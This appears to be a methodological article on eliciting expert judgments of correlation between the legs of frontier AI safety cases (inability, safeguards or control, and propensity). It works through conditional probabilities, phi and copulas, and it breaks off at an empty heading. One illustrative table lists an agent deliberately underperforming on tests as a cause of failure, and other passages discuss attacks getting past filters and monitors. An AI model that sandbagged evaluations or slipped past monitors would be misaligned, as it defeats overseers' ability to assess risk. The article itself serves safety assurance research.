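# Eliciting expert judgments of correlation between AI assurance arguments

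## What does it mean for two safety arguments to be correlated?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and a regulator or some other responsible person reads them before deciding whether the system may run. The method began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Since 2024 it has also spread to frontier AI, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. Feakins and colleagues think the method lost something when it spread to AI, because AI developers mostly argue for safety at the moment of release,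 whereas an aircraft maker builds the argument from the first design decisions through to scrapping.

A single argument usually leaves some doubt about a serious claim, so safety cases often include several. Engineers call each argument for the same claim a leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system depends on software. One leg concerned how the software was developed, and the other concerned tests and analysis of the finished product.

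*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments for AI into a few families, three of which cover most of what developers now write. Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs on its own. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent will not cause a cyberattack that does over a billion dollars of damage in the next year.

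- **Inability.** The agent could not carry out such an attack even with nothing in its way. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways to do it, builds stand-in tasks, trains the model further on those tasks, and finds that it still fails them.
- **Safeguards.** Filters on users' requests and monitors on the agent's actions would stop the attack even if the agent were able to mount it. Here too a red team tries to get through. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument.
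- **Propensity.** The agent would not do it, even if it could and nobody stopped it. It refuses such requests and does not start attacks of its own accord, and it has behaved this way across a wide range of tests. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness.

A leg fails when someone has accepted its conclusion but the conclusion is false. The billion-dollar attack can happen only if all three legs fail, meaning that the agent is able to carry out the attack, nothing stops it, and the agent goes ahead with it.

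Real assessments have roughly this shape. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined AI agents inside four large developers, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the case for safety currently rests mostly on the inability argument, which Clymer and colleagues expected to fail first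 as models improve. How much the other arguments add therefore matters a good deal, and that depends on how likely the arguments are to be wrong together.

### Two meanings of dependence

People who call two safety arguments "correlated" may mean that two protections tend to fail on the same occasions. Suppose the coding agent sits behind a filter that reads requests and a monitor that watches actions. Their failures are correlated if phrasings that get past the filter are more likely than others to get past the monitor. This is a correlation between events, so anyone with enough prompts can measure it by counting. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that protections with exactly the same failure modes give no more protection together than one of them alone.

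Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn against measuring the overlap in safeguards' failures by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which harmful requests got through. An attacker who tailors a new prompt to each safeguard never tests both on the same input, so the comparison mostly shows which harmful requests are easy to get out of the model by one route or another. It doesn't show whether a single prompt would beat both safeguards, or how the assembled system would hold up against someone attacking all of it at once.

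In the other sense, correlation is between a reviewer's beliefs, and it can exist even when nothing in the world connects the facts those beliefs are about. Whether the coding agent can carry out a billion-dollar attack is a single unknown fact that does not vary from one occasion to the next, so a reviewer who puts a 5% chance on the inability leg failing is stating a degree of belief. The inability and safeguards legs both assume that the red team was about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. A weak red team would miss both the agent's abilities and the holes in the filters. A reviewer who learned that the inability leg had failed for this reason should therefore trust the safeguards leg less, even though the agent's skill did nothing to weaken the filters.

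Bloomfield and Littlewood base their account of diverse arguments on the distinction between the probability that a system fails, which describes uncertainty in the world, and confidence in a claim about the system, which describes someone's beliefs, including the belief that the argument's assumptions are true. They call two arguments independent if the doubts multiply: two arguments that each give 90% confidence in a claim would together give 99%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They did not expect arguments to be independent often.

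Their main example shows why. In one leg, engineers run the software on 4,603 randomly chosen demands without a failure, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This leg assumes that the test demands resemble real ones. In the other leg, mathematicians prove that the program meets its formal specification. This leg assumes that the specification captures what the engineers wanted. Doubt about one assumption can spread to the other, even though they look very different. Someone who discovered that the test demands were unrealistic would learn that the team did not understand the system's real use very well, and so would have reason to worry about the specification too. Evidence can also link the legs directly, since a single failure in testing refutes the proof leg's claim that the software has no faults.

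Bloomfield and Littlewood also put numbers on the loss. Take a leg with a 10% chance that its assumption is false, and a 10% doubt about the claim even if the assumption is true. If a false assumption makes the claim false, which is the cautious way to count, total doubt is at most 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so one leg gives 81% confidence. Now add a second leg of the same quality, and let *r* be the chance that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs earn no more credit than one, doubt is at most 0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*. With *r* = 0.01, the value under independence, confidence rises to 89.1%. With *r* = 0.05 it rises only to 85.5%. With *r* = 0.1, where the two assumptions are always false together, it stays at 81% and the second leg has bought nothing. (They first derive this formula for assumptions that can never both be true, which does not fit assumptions that are each 90% likely.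 The cautious rule about two sound legs gives the same formula without that condition.)

These figures depend heavily on the cautious rule. If two sound legs instead make the claim certain, confidence with independent assumptions is 97.2% rather than 89.1%. Changing the rule therefore moves the result as much as raising *r* from 0.01 to 0.1. The figures illustrate a mechanism, but they don't show how much a second leg would help in practice.

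*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a trial AI safety case, written for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. Two of the case's claims about what the agent cannot do relied on the same testing method. The case also claimed that four properties of its controls were jointly sufficient, which holds only if no single failure mode affects all four. The paper lists both problems as open doubts of high severity.

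### The arithmetic of two legs

The same probability rules apply whether two events tend to happen together or our doubts about two claims are connected. Let *A* be the event that the coding agent's inability leg fails and *B* the event that its safeguards leg fails. We set propensity aside for now. Suppose reviewers give each event, considered separately, a probability of 0.05. These are the marginal probabilities, written *p* for *A* and *q* for *B*.

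If the legs are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Without independence, the marginals alone say surprisingly little. Both legs cannot fail more often than either one does, so the joint probability is at most 0.05. At the other end, the two failures might never coincide, and the joint probability would be 0. The general limits carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

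$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p,\, q)$$

If we know only that each of two safety arguments is 95% reliable, we can't tell whether the risk of both failing is 1 in 400 or 1 in 20. The first figure assumes the arguments fail independently. The second is the maximum possible risk, and is twenty times higher.

One way to specify the dependence between the two legs is the conditional probability P(B|A), the probability that the safeguards leg fails given that the inability leg has failed. It equals the joint probability divided by P(A). If the legs are independent, P(B|A) is 0.05, because the failure of the inability leg doesn't change the probability that the safeguards leg fails. At the top of the range, it is 1. If a reviewer settles on 0.145, the joint probability is 0.05 × 0.145 = 0.00725.

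Another way is a correlation. Code each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, compute the ordinary correlation coefficient, and the result is phi (φ). It measures how far the joint probability departs from independence, divided by the spread of the two variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Rearranged, this gives the joint probability from phi:

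$$P(A \text{ and } B) = pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With both marginals at 0.05 the square root is 0.0475. A phi of 0.1, which most people would call weak, adds 0.00475 to the independent 0.0025 and brings the joint probability to 0.00725. That is 2.9 times the independent figure, and it is the same 0.00725 that P(B|A) = 0.145 produced. (For quantities that vary along a scale, such as the size of a loss, analysts usually carry the dependence in a function called a copula. Two yes/no events need only the one extra number.)

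An unlikely shared cause can produce a phi of that size. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protective barriers at the underground experiments of the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes the chance that one cause defeats both barriers from the chance that they fail separately. If we make the same distinction for the two legs and keep each leg's failure probability at 0.05, a shared cause with a probability of 0.005 raises the joint probability from 0.0025 to about 0.0070. The shared cause accounts for most of that joint probability, even though it is a tenth as likely as either leg's failure.

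A second leg can still be useful when it is correlated with the first. With phi at 0.1, it cuts the risk from 0.05 to 0.00725. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise point out that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, and that correlation only reduces the benefit.

Dependence can also strengthen a safety case, depending on how its claims fit together. Legs are alternatives, so the top claim fails only if all of them fail. Within a single leg, the claims often form a chain, and one false claim breaks it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treated seven components of a cyber-misuse case as independent links in such a chain, and found that each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Independence is close to the worst case here. If each of the seven claims has a 0.7% chance of being false, the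 probability that all are true is between 95.1% and 99.3%, whatever the dependence, and overlap among the doubts can only raise it.

The gap widens when the doubts are larger. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a caregiving robot with three layers that must all hold. The probability that they do is 0.787 if the layers are independent and 0.857 with conditional probabilities instead. The same overlap would weaken an argument whose legs are alternatives, where only one has to hold, so a reviewer needs to know which structure a dependence figure applies to.

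### Why a bare correlation misleads for rare events

Phi is a poor guide for rare events, even though it seems natural to report because correlations are familiar. The table keeps phi at 0.1 and varies only each leg's probability of failure.

| Chance that each leg fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with phi = 0.1 | Ratio | Chance that B fails given that A has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
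| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00725 | 2.9 | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 10.9 | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 | 0.101 |

The same "weak" correlation that barely matters when each leg fails one time in five multiplies the joint risk a hundredfold when each leg fails one time in a thousand. Safety cases for catastrophic harm aim for the low failure rates at the bottom of the table.

Phi's range causes trouble too. It can reach 1 only if the two marginals are equal. Suppose the developer improves its filters, and reviewers now give the safeguards leg a failure probability of 0.01, with the inability leg still at 0.05. The strongest possible dependence is that the inability leg fails every time the safeguards leg does, which makes the joint probability 0.01. Then

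$$\varphi_{\max} = \frac{0.01 - 0.0005}{\sqrt{0.0475 \times 0.0099}} \approx 0.44$$

Here the inability leg adds nothing, since the risk is 0.01 with or without it. Yet a reader who sees "correlation 0.44" will probably take it for a moderate link, and a reviewer who answers 0.6 has given a value that is impossible with these marginals. Low values of phi can mislead too. If both legs again have a failure probability of 0.05, two failures that never coincide have a phi of only −0.053, which looks like no relationship. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, phi values from pairs with different marginals are not comparable until they are rescaled. P(B|A) also has limits (it cannot exceed 0.2 in the first case), but it describes a situation that a reviewer can picture.

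### Why someone has to judge

In principle, we can find the joint failure rate of two filters on a stream of prompts by counting, but this can be infeasible in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected older model as their main target because, on a model that resists attack well, some safeguards have breach rates so near zero that phi is undefined, since its formula divides by zero.

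The correlation between the legs of a safety case is much harder to estimate from data. Suppose the true probability that both legs fail is either 0.0025 or 0.00725. In a thousand comparable safety cases with known outcomes, we would expect 2.5 joint failures at the lower probability and about 7 at the higher. Nobody has a thousand comparable cases for frontier models, or even a hundred, and each new model differs from the last in ways that affect this probability. A joint failure would also be a catastrophe, so no one would choose to wait for the data.

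That leaves expert judgment, as safety engineers have found before. Bloomfield and Littlewood called it a "huge difficulty" to assign values to the quantities in their formulas. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, observe that software is often so new that past experience rarely supports a claim about it. Their model of a testing leg and a proof leg has twelve parameters that an expert must set, including how much an error in the specification should raise doubt about the standard used to decide whether each test run passed.

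## What can an expert be asked about dependence?

When an expert believes that two things are related, the number they give for the strength of the link depends a good deal on how the analyst asks for it. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the ways of asking and identifies 53 publications in which analysts used them for a risk or decision analysis. Most of the questions come from work on quantities that vary along a scale, such as costs, rainfall or height. Several of them don't work for the legs of a safety case, because each leg either holds or fails.

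### Eight questions about height and weight

Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use the heights and weights of adult men to explain some of the questions an expert can be asked. The analyst usually wants to end up with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. In this example, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the men's ranks by height and their ranks by weight. It is 1 if the taller of two men is always the heavier, and −1 if the taller is always the lighter.

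The table lists eight questions about the same men. Its last column shows how an expert who believes ρ is 0.5 should answer each one.

| Format | Question | Allowed answers | Answer if independent | Conversion | Answer if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between height and weight? | −1 to 1 | 0 | none needed | 0.5 |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong and negative) to 7 (very strong and positive)? | 1 to 7 | 4 | ρ = (S − 4)/3 | between 5 and 6 |
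| Ratio of correlations | You have already judged how weight correlates with height. How many times as large is its correlation with age? | depends on earlier answers | 0 | new correlation = ratio × old one | 1, if the old one was also 0.5 |
| Conditional probability | A man is taller than the median. How likely is he to be heavier than the median? | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | r = sin(π(P − 0.5)) | 0.67 |
| Joint probability | How likely is a man to be above the median in both? | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | double it, then as for conditional probability | 0.34 |
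| Quadrant probability | How likely is a man to be on the same side of the median in both? | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | β = 2P − 1, then r = sin(πβ/2) | 0.67 |
| Concordance | Pick two men at random. If the first is lighter, how likely is he also to be shorter? | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | τ = 2P − 1, then r = sin(πτ/2) | 0.67 |
| Expected conditional quantile | A man is at the 70th percentile for height. At what percentile do you expect his weight? | 30th to 70th | 50th | ρ = (answer − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) | 60th percentile |

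Here *r* is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The formulas for *r* hold only under a normal copula, which assumes that the two quantities depend on each other as two jointly normal quantities would. Under that assumption r = 2 sin(πρ/6), which is always within 0.02 of ρ. Blomqvist's β and Kendall's τ are two other correlation measures, and both follow from the expert's answer without any assumption about the copula. Kendall's τ is the chance that two randomly chosen men rank the same way in height and weight, minus the chance that they rank in opposite ways.

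At the median, the answer to any one of the conditional, joint and quadrant questions determines the other two. Let *a* be the share of men who are above the median in both height and weight. Half of all men are above the median height, so a share of 0.5 − *a* are tall but light. Half of all men are below the median weight, so the share who are both short and light is *a*. The answer to the joint question is therefore *a*, and the answer to both the conditional question (*a*/0.5) and the quadrant question (*a* + *a*) is 2*a*. An expert who answers 0.67 to the conditional question and 0.8 to the quadrant question has made a mistake, and the analyst can show them that the two answers conflict.

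This equality holds only at the median. Analysts often want to know about extremes, so they may ask how likely a man in the top tenth for height is to be in the top tenth for weight. If height and weight were independent, the answer would be 0.1, and the joint probability of being in the top tenth for both would be 0.01.

People can give impossible answers to the conditional quantile question. Told that a man is at the 70th percentile for height, some will put his expected weight at the 80th. Unless height determines weight completely, his expected weight has to be closer to the middle than his height is, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. In Clemen and Reilly's example, the answer is the 60th percentile, which gives ρ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. They suggest asking about several heights and fitting a line through the answers. The formula assumes that the answers lie on a line.

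The verbal scale is much coarser than the others. Its steps are a third apart, so an expert can only express a correlation between 0 and 0.33 by answering with a fraction. "Very strong" becomes a perfect correlation of 1, which is more than most people mean by it.

Ratios are useful when several factors influence the same quantity and the expert has already judged the correlation for one of them. If weight correlates 0.5 with height, and the expert thinks its link with age is 0.6 times as strong, the correlation with age is 0.3. Earlier answers limit later ones, though. If height and age are unrelated, the squares of the two correlations cannot add up to more than 1, so the ratio in this example cannot exceed about 1.7. The analyst has to work out such limits during the interview. The format was meant to get experts to think about relative influence, but Werner and colleagues report that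 experts often kept thinking about the correlations themselves.

### Why no question is best on every count

Werner and colleagues compare the questions by several criteria and conclude that no question meets all of them. The answer should concern something observable, so that others can find it credible and the analyst can defend it, and it should rest on probability theory. Experts should be able to answer without much difficulty. The answer should go into the analyst's model as directly as possible, since every conversion risks changing what the expert meant. A set of answers should be coherent, meaning that all of them can be true together. It also helps to have data for scoring the experts.

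The quantities people can observe tend to be the hard ones to judge. Conditional and joint probabilities concern observable things, such as whether a tall man is also heavy, but experts in earlier studies rated them the most difficult of the questions they were asked. Nobody can observe a correlation in a single man, and its exact meaning is hard to explain, yet people with some knowledge of statistics find it easy to give one. When Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to rate difficulty on a seven-point scale, direct correlation averaged 3.0, and concordance and conditional quantiles each averaged about 3.8. The students had all met correlation before, which probably explains part of the gap. Direct correlation was also the most accurate of the six methods compared in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000).

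The question that best fits the model may be hard for experts to answer. About 61% of the applications that Werner and colleagues found used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. In its basic form, the analyst fills it in with conditional probabilities. Analysts who need these naturally ask for them, and conditional probability was the most common choice even though experts find it hard. An analyst using a copula would rather have a rank correlation. Converting a conditional probability into a rank correlation requires choosing a copula, and the expert may have no view about copulas.

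Coherence gets harder to keep as the number of quantities grows. If height correlates 0.9 with weight, and weight correlates 0.9 with waist size, then height and waist size must correlate at least 0.62. An expert who judges the pairs one at a time can easily miss this. Clemen and Reilly give an example about an imaginary airline that is thinking of buying a used plane. They took four non-zero correlations between the uncertain quantities and shifted each one up by 0.25, down by 0.25, or not at all. They had found an average error of about 0.25 in their study of the students. Of the 81 combinations, five were mathematically impossible.

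Analysts can prevent impossible answers by telling the expert the permitted range before each question. Werner and colleagues point out that this makes the questions less intuitive, because the expert has to think about the limits as well as the dependence. A less demanding remedy is to show the expert the whole table of joint probabilities. Moskowitz and Sarin did this in 1983 after their experts gave incoherent conditional probabilities, and the answers improved a lot.

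Clemen and Reilly recommend asking more than one question. The analyst works out what the expert's first answer implies for another question, and asks whether the expert accepts that too. If the expert said that ρ is 0.5 for men's height and weight, the analyst would explain that the lighter of two randomly chosen men is then also the shorter about two times in three. If that sounds wrong to the expert, they revise the 0.5.

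### Legs that hold or fail

In the coding agent's safety case, the inability leg and the safeguards leg each have a 5% chance of failing. Each leg either holds or fails, so it has no 70th percentile, and asking whether it is above its median makes little sense. That rules out the conditional quantile and the median versions of the other questions.

The counterpart to the quadrant question is how likely the two legs are to turn out the same way. It is a poor question because both legs will probably hold whatever the dependence. If they are independent, the answer is 90.5%. If P(B|A) is 14.5%, the chance of joint failure nearly triples, but the answer rises only to 91.5%, a difference too small for any reviewer to detect.

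Concordance fails because it needs a population of cases to draw from. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an analyst who wants to know how the size of an endangered tree frog population depends on temperature. There is only one such population, so the expert would have to imagine two, each with its own size and temperature, and judge whether the cooler one would also be the smaller. Clemen and Reilly think the method may be less useful for such one-time events. A reviewer of the coding agent would have to imagine two independent safety cases, and most imagined pairs would not help because the legs would hold in both.

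Experts can still be asked for a correlation directly, but for two yes/no events that correlation is phi, which is easy to misread. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) gives an example from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died (1%), and of 158 unvaccinated patients, 19 died (12%), but the phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23. According to Pohle and colleagues, this is because phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. Vaccination and recovery were far from that, since most of the unvaccinated patients recovered too.

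Pohle and colleagues recommend Cole's coefficient and Yule's Q instead. Cole's coefficient is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds its value under independence, divided by the largest excess that the marginals allow. For negative dependence, it uses the largest shortfall. Yule's Q rescales the odds ratio, which here compares the odds of recovery with and without vaccination, to run from −1 to 1. In the smallpox data, Cole's coefficient is 0.83 and Q is 0.86. Both summarize dependence better than phi does, but they are not necessarily good questions to ask an expert. If the safeguards leg has a 14.5% chance of failing given that the inability leg has failed, then phi and Cole's coefficient are both 0.1, while Q is 0.57. A reviewer asked for "the correlation" could defend either number.

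The verbal scale has the same problem, though its mild wording makes it easy to overlook. If a reviewer picks 5, one step above "no relationship", the formula gives 0.33. If the analyst treats that as phi, the chance that the safeguards leg fails given that the inability leg has failed rises from 5% to 37%. Few people who pick the mildest positive option can mean an increase that large. Analysts of human error in nuclear plants avoid the problem by tying their verbal levels directly to conditional probabilities.

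The joint probability question still makes sense for legs, and its answer is exactly the number needed for the safety case. But the reviewer has no reference point for choosing between answers such as 1 in 400 and 1 in 138. Werner and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the probability of two events happening together.

Conditional probability is the best measure to ask for. An analyst can ask the reviewer, "Suppose you learned that the inability leg was wrong. How likely would you then think it that the safeguards leg was wrong too?" The answer can range from 0 to 1, or from 0 to q/p if the safeguards leg is the less likely one to fail. An answer equal to the probability the reviewer already gave for the safeguards leg alone, here 5%, means the two legs are independent. Clemen and Reilly otherwise argue for correlations, but they think conditional probabilities may be much more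 straightforward for parts of a nuclear reactor that either work or have failed, since experts usually reason about such parts in terms of causes.

The analyst can check the answer by asking the question the other way round. Suppose the inability leg has a 5% chance of failing and the safeguards leg 1%, and the reviewer says that the safeguards leg would have a 10% chance of failing if the inability leg had failed. The probability that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The chance that the inability leg has failed, given that the safeguards leg has, must therefore be 0.005 / 0.01 = 50%, so a reviewer who answers 10% to both questions is being inconsistent.

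It may also help to ask about frequencies: of 100 safety cases whose inability leg turned out to be wrong, in how many would the safeguards leg also be wrong? Werner and colleagues report that such wording made judgments of single quantities easier and more accurate. Because the 100 cases are imaginary, though, the answer may be no easier to check.

With a third leg, the reviewer has to suppose that both the inability leg and the safeguards leg have failed, and then judge the propensity leg. In the studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, experts became more uneasy as they were asked to suppose more things.

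### Asking about causes

A harder problem is that the conditional question doesn't specify why the first leg failed. If the inability leg failed because the red team was weak, the safeguards leg is in doubt too, but if it failed because a new software tool made the agent more capable after the tests, the safeguards may be fine. To give a single conditional probability, the reviewer has to average over all such reasons in their head.

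Analysts can do the averaging for them. Werner and colleagues describe a method that Arbenz and Canestraro developed for insurance losses in 2012. The expert lists every cause that could plausibly make the first loss extreme. For each cause, the expert then judges how likely it is to be present if the first loss is extreme, and how likely the second loss is to be extreme if that cause is present. The analyst multiplies each pair of answers and adds up the products:

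$$P(B \mid A) \approx \sum_j P(B \mid \text{cause}_j)\, P(\text{cause}_j \mid A)$$

Here is how it might go for the coding agent, with made-up numbers.

| Why the inability leg failed | Chance that this was the reason | Chance that the safeguards leg fails in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team was weak | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| The agent deliberately did badly in the tests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
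| Anything else | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.145 |

The total is still 14.5%, but a critic can now see where it comes from. More than half is due to the weak red team, so a critic who disagrees can dispute that row. The causes must not overlap, or the sum counts some failures twice. Also, once the cause is known, learning that the inability leg failed must not change the probability that the safeguards leg fails. Arbenz and Canestraro reported that their experts, who were actuaries, found the method easy.

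Another version starts from the causes. For each one, the expert judges how likely the leg is to fail if that cause is present and all the others are absent. The analyst combines the answers by assuming that each cause acts independently of the rest, an arrangement that the literature calls a noisy-OR. If the causes have chances *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ of making the leg fail, and *w*₀ covers causes that nobody listed, the leg fails with probability

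$$1 - (1-w_0)(1-w_1)(1-w_2)(1-w_3)$$

when all three are present. Three causes then need four judgments, where a full table of conditional probabilities would need eight. In an experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel, people first learned by trial and error what made an imaginary rock float, and their answers to questions of this kind were closer to the truth than their direct conditional probabilities.

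Both methods assume that dependence between the two legs comes from a shared cause, and it often does. Bedford, Werner and Quigley (2017), in *Dependence Elicitation for Risk and Decision Analysis*, note that quantities in a model often move together because of factors that the model leaves out. However, both methods rely on someone's judgment of which causes to list. A shared cause that nobody thinks of ends up in the "anything else" row, where the reviewer has probably assumed that the legs are close to independent.

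Some reviewers will not want to give a number. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes methods for eliciting dependence as still underdeveloped and calls for new ones that suit experts who know nothing about copulas. Where no defensible information about dependence exists, it suggests falling back on the Fréchet limits, which here are 0 and 0.05 for the probability that both legs fail. Even a vague answer narrows this range. If a reviewer will say only that one leg's failure makes the other's no less likely, the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.0025. If a reviewer puts the probability of one leg failing, given that the other has, between 10% and 40%, the range narrows to between 0.005 and 0.02.

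## How do a few answers become a joint probability?

If a reviewer estimates how likely the safeguards leg is to fail given that the inability leg has failed, multiplying that estimate by the 5% chance that the inability leg fails gives the joint probability. But the reviewer thinks the inability leg is unlikely to fail and has never seen it happen, and ordinary situations are easier to think about. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Judgment research coda*, reports that experts "quickly buy into" questions about whether two quantities both lie above their medians. So an analyst may prefer to ask about the middle of the range and calculate what the answer implies for the extremes, often using a copula.

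### What a copula is

Suppose we replace every man's height and weight by his percentiles among all men, written as numbers between 0 and 1. Each man becomes a point in a square. The points are spread evenly from left to right, because a tenth of men are always in the shortest tenth, and evenly from bottom to top for the same reason. The only thing left to describe is where the points crowd together. If height and weight were independent, the points would fill the square evenly. If taller men were always heavier, they would all lie on the diagonal. The copula is the distribution of the points over the square.

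The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution splits in this way into its marginals and a copula:

$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) = C\big(F(x),\, G(y)\big)$$

Here *F* and *G* turn a height and a weight into percentiles, and *C*(*u*, *v*) is the share of points in the square that lie at most *u* across and *v* up. The theorem also works in reverse, so any marginals and any copula together make a proper joint distribution. An analyst can therefore take the marginals from one source and the dependence from another. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes doing this for AI risks that vary along a scale, such as costs and delays, though its worked example is a simulated delivery business.

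In practice, the analyst picks a family of copulas with one adjustable number, and the expert's answer sets that number. Werner and colleagues found little experience of eliciting copulas from experts, most of it in banking and insurance.

### Giving a leg a median

A leg has no median, but it often depends on a quantity that does. For the inability leg, let *X* be how much help the coding agent gives an attacker. The leg fails if *X* passes the limit above which a billion-dollar attack becomes feasible. For the safeguards leg, let *Y* be the share of attack attempts that get past the filters and monitors, with its own limit. If a reviewer gives each leg a 5% chance of failure, each limit is at the 95th percentile of the reviewer's distribution for that quantity. Both legs fail if *X* and *Y* are both in their worst 5%, which is a small corner of the square.

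*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) treats automated vehicles in a similar way, with time as the quantity. It estimates how likely a car is to have had both a safety failure and a security failure by a given time. In one setting, a normal copula with a correlation of 0.65 made this more than twice as likely as under independence, while a correlation of −0.65 made it over 90% less likely.

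### One answer, several joint probabilities

Suppose an expert says that if *Y* is above its median, there is a 70% chance that *X* is above its median too. The chance that both are above their medians is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The earlier conversion formula for a normal copula gives

$$r = \sin(0.2\pi) \approx 0.59$$

With this correlation, the chance that both quantities are in their worst 5% is about 0.015, six times the 0.0025 that independence gives.

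But the expert never mentioned a normal copula, and other families fit the same answer. One of them, the Clayton copula, has the formula

$$C(u,v) = \left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

Setting *C*(0.5, 0.5) to 0.35 gives θ ≈ 1.31, and *C*(0.05, 0.05) is then about 0.030. The Clayton copula concentrates its points in the low corner, but our legs fail at the high end, so the analyst has to rotate the square by 180 degrees, which gives a reverse Clayton copula. The rotation doesn't affect the probability at the medians, but without it the analyst would get 0.005 for the corner instead of 0.030.

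The table gives the results for four common families. All four match the expert's 70%.

| Copula | Both in their worst 5% | *Y* in its worst 5%, given that *X* is | *Y* in its worst 1%, given that *X* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, for comparison | 0.0025 | 5% | 1% |
| Frank | 0.008 | 16% | 4% |
| Normal | 0.015 | 30% | 18% |
| Gumbel | 0.025 | 51% | 49% |
| Reverse Clayton | 0.030 | 59% | 59% |

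The normal and reverse Clayton copulas differ by a factor of two at the worst 5% and by a factor of more than three at the worst 1%. The gap keeps growing because the copulas differ in tail dependence, the limit that the conditional probability approaches at ever more extreme values. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) notes that this limit is zero for the normal and Frank copulas. In our example, it is 0.49 for the Gumbel copula and 0.59 for the reverse Clayton.

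Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.59, the dependence between *X* and *Y* can fade to nothing at the extremes, because the more extreme *X* is, the further we expect *Y* to fall short of it. If *X* is three standard deviations above its mean on the normal scale, we expect *Y* to be only 0.59 × 3 ≈ 1.8 above. If *X* is five above, we expect *Y* to be 2.9 above.

To address this, Aspinall also asks how likely *Y* is to be above its 95th percentile if *X* is above its own. If the two are independent, the answer is 5%. The analyst compares this answer with the one about medians to choose between the four families in the table. When Aspinall and his colleagues asked experts how melting, snowfall and ice discharge depend on one another in Greenland and Antarctica, they represented one expert's answers with a mixture of normal and reverse Clayton copulas. Aspinall warns that copulas without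 tail dependence are not conservative, and mentions the accusation that they encouraged excessive risk-taking on Wall Street.

For two legs that each have a 5% chance of failing, though, the tail question is the same as the conditional question about the legs. Answering it gives the joint probability, so the copula adds nothing. The question about medians then serves mainly as a check. For instance, answers of 60% to the median question and 15% to the tail question are consistent with a normal copula. A copula is more useful when the limits may move, because it also gives the joint probability at limits nobody asked about. In his slides on dependence elicitation, Morales Napoles listed as an open question whether experts can tell a normal copula from a lopsided one.

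Dependence doesn't always make this much difference. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* computes the expected loss from an outbreak under eleven sets of assumptions about dependence. Across the eleven sets, the upper bound on the probability that the loss exceeds 3 million ranges only from 0.46 to 0.53. That threshold lies near the middle of the more pessimistic loss distributions, so many combinations of inputs can exceed it. By contrast, two legs fail together only in the corner of the square, where copulas disagree most.

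### Three legs, and correlations that contradict one another

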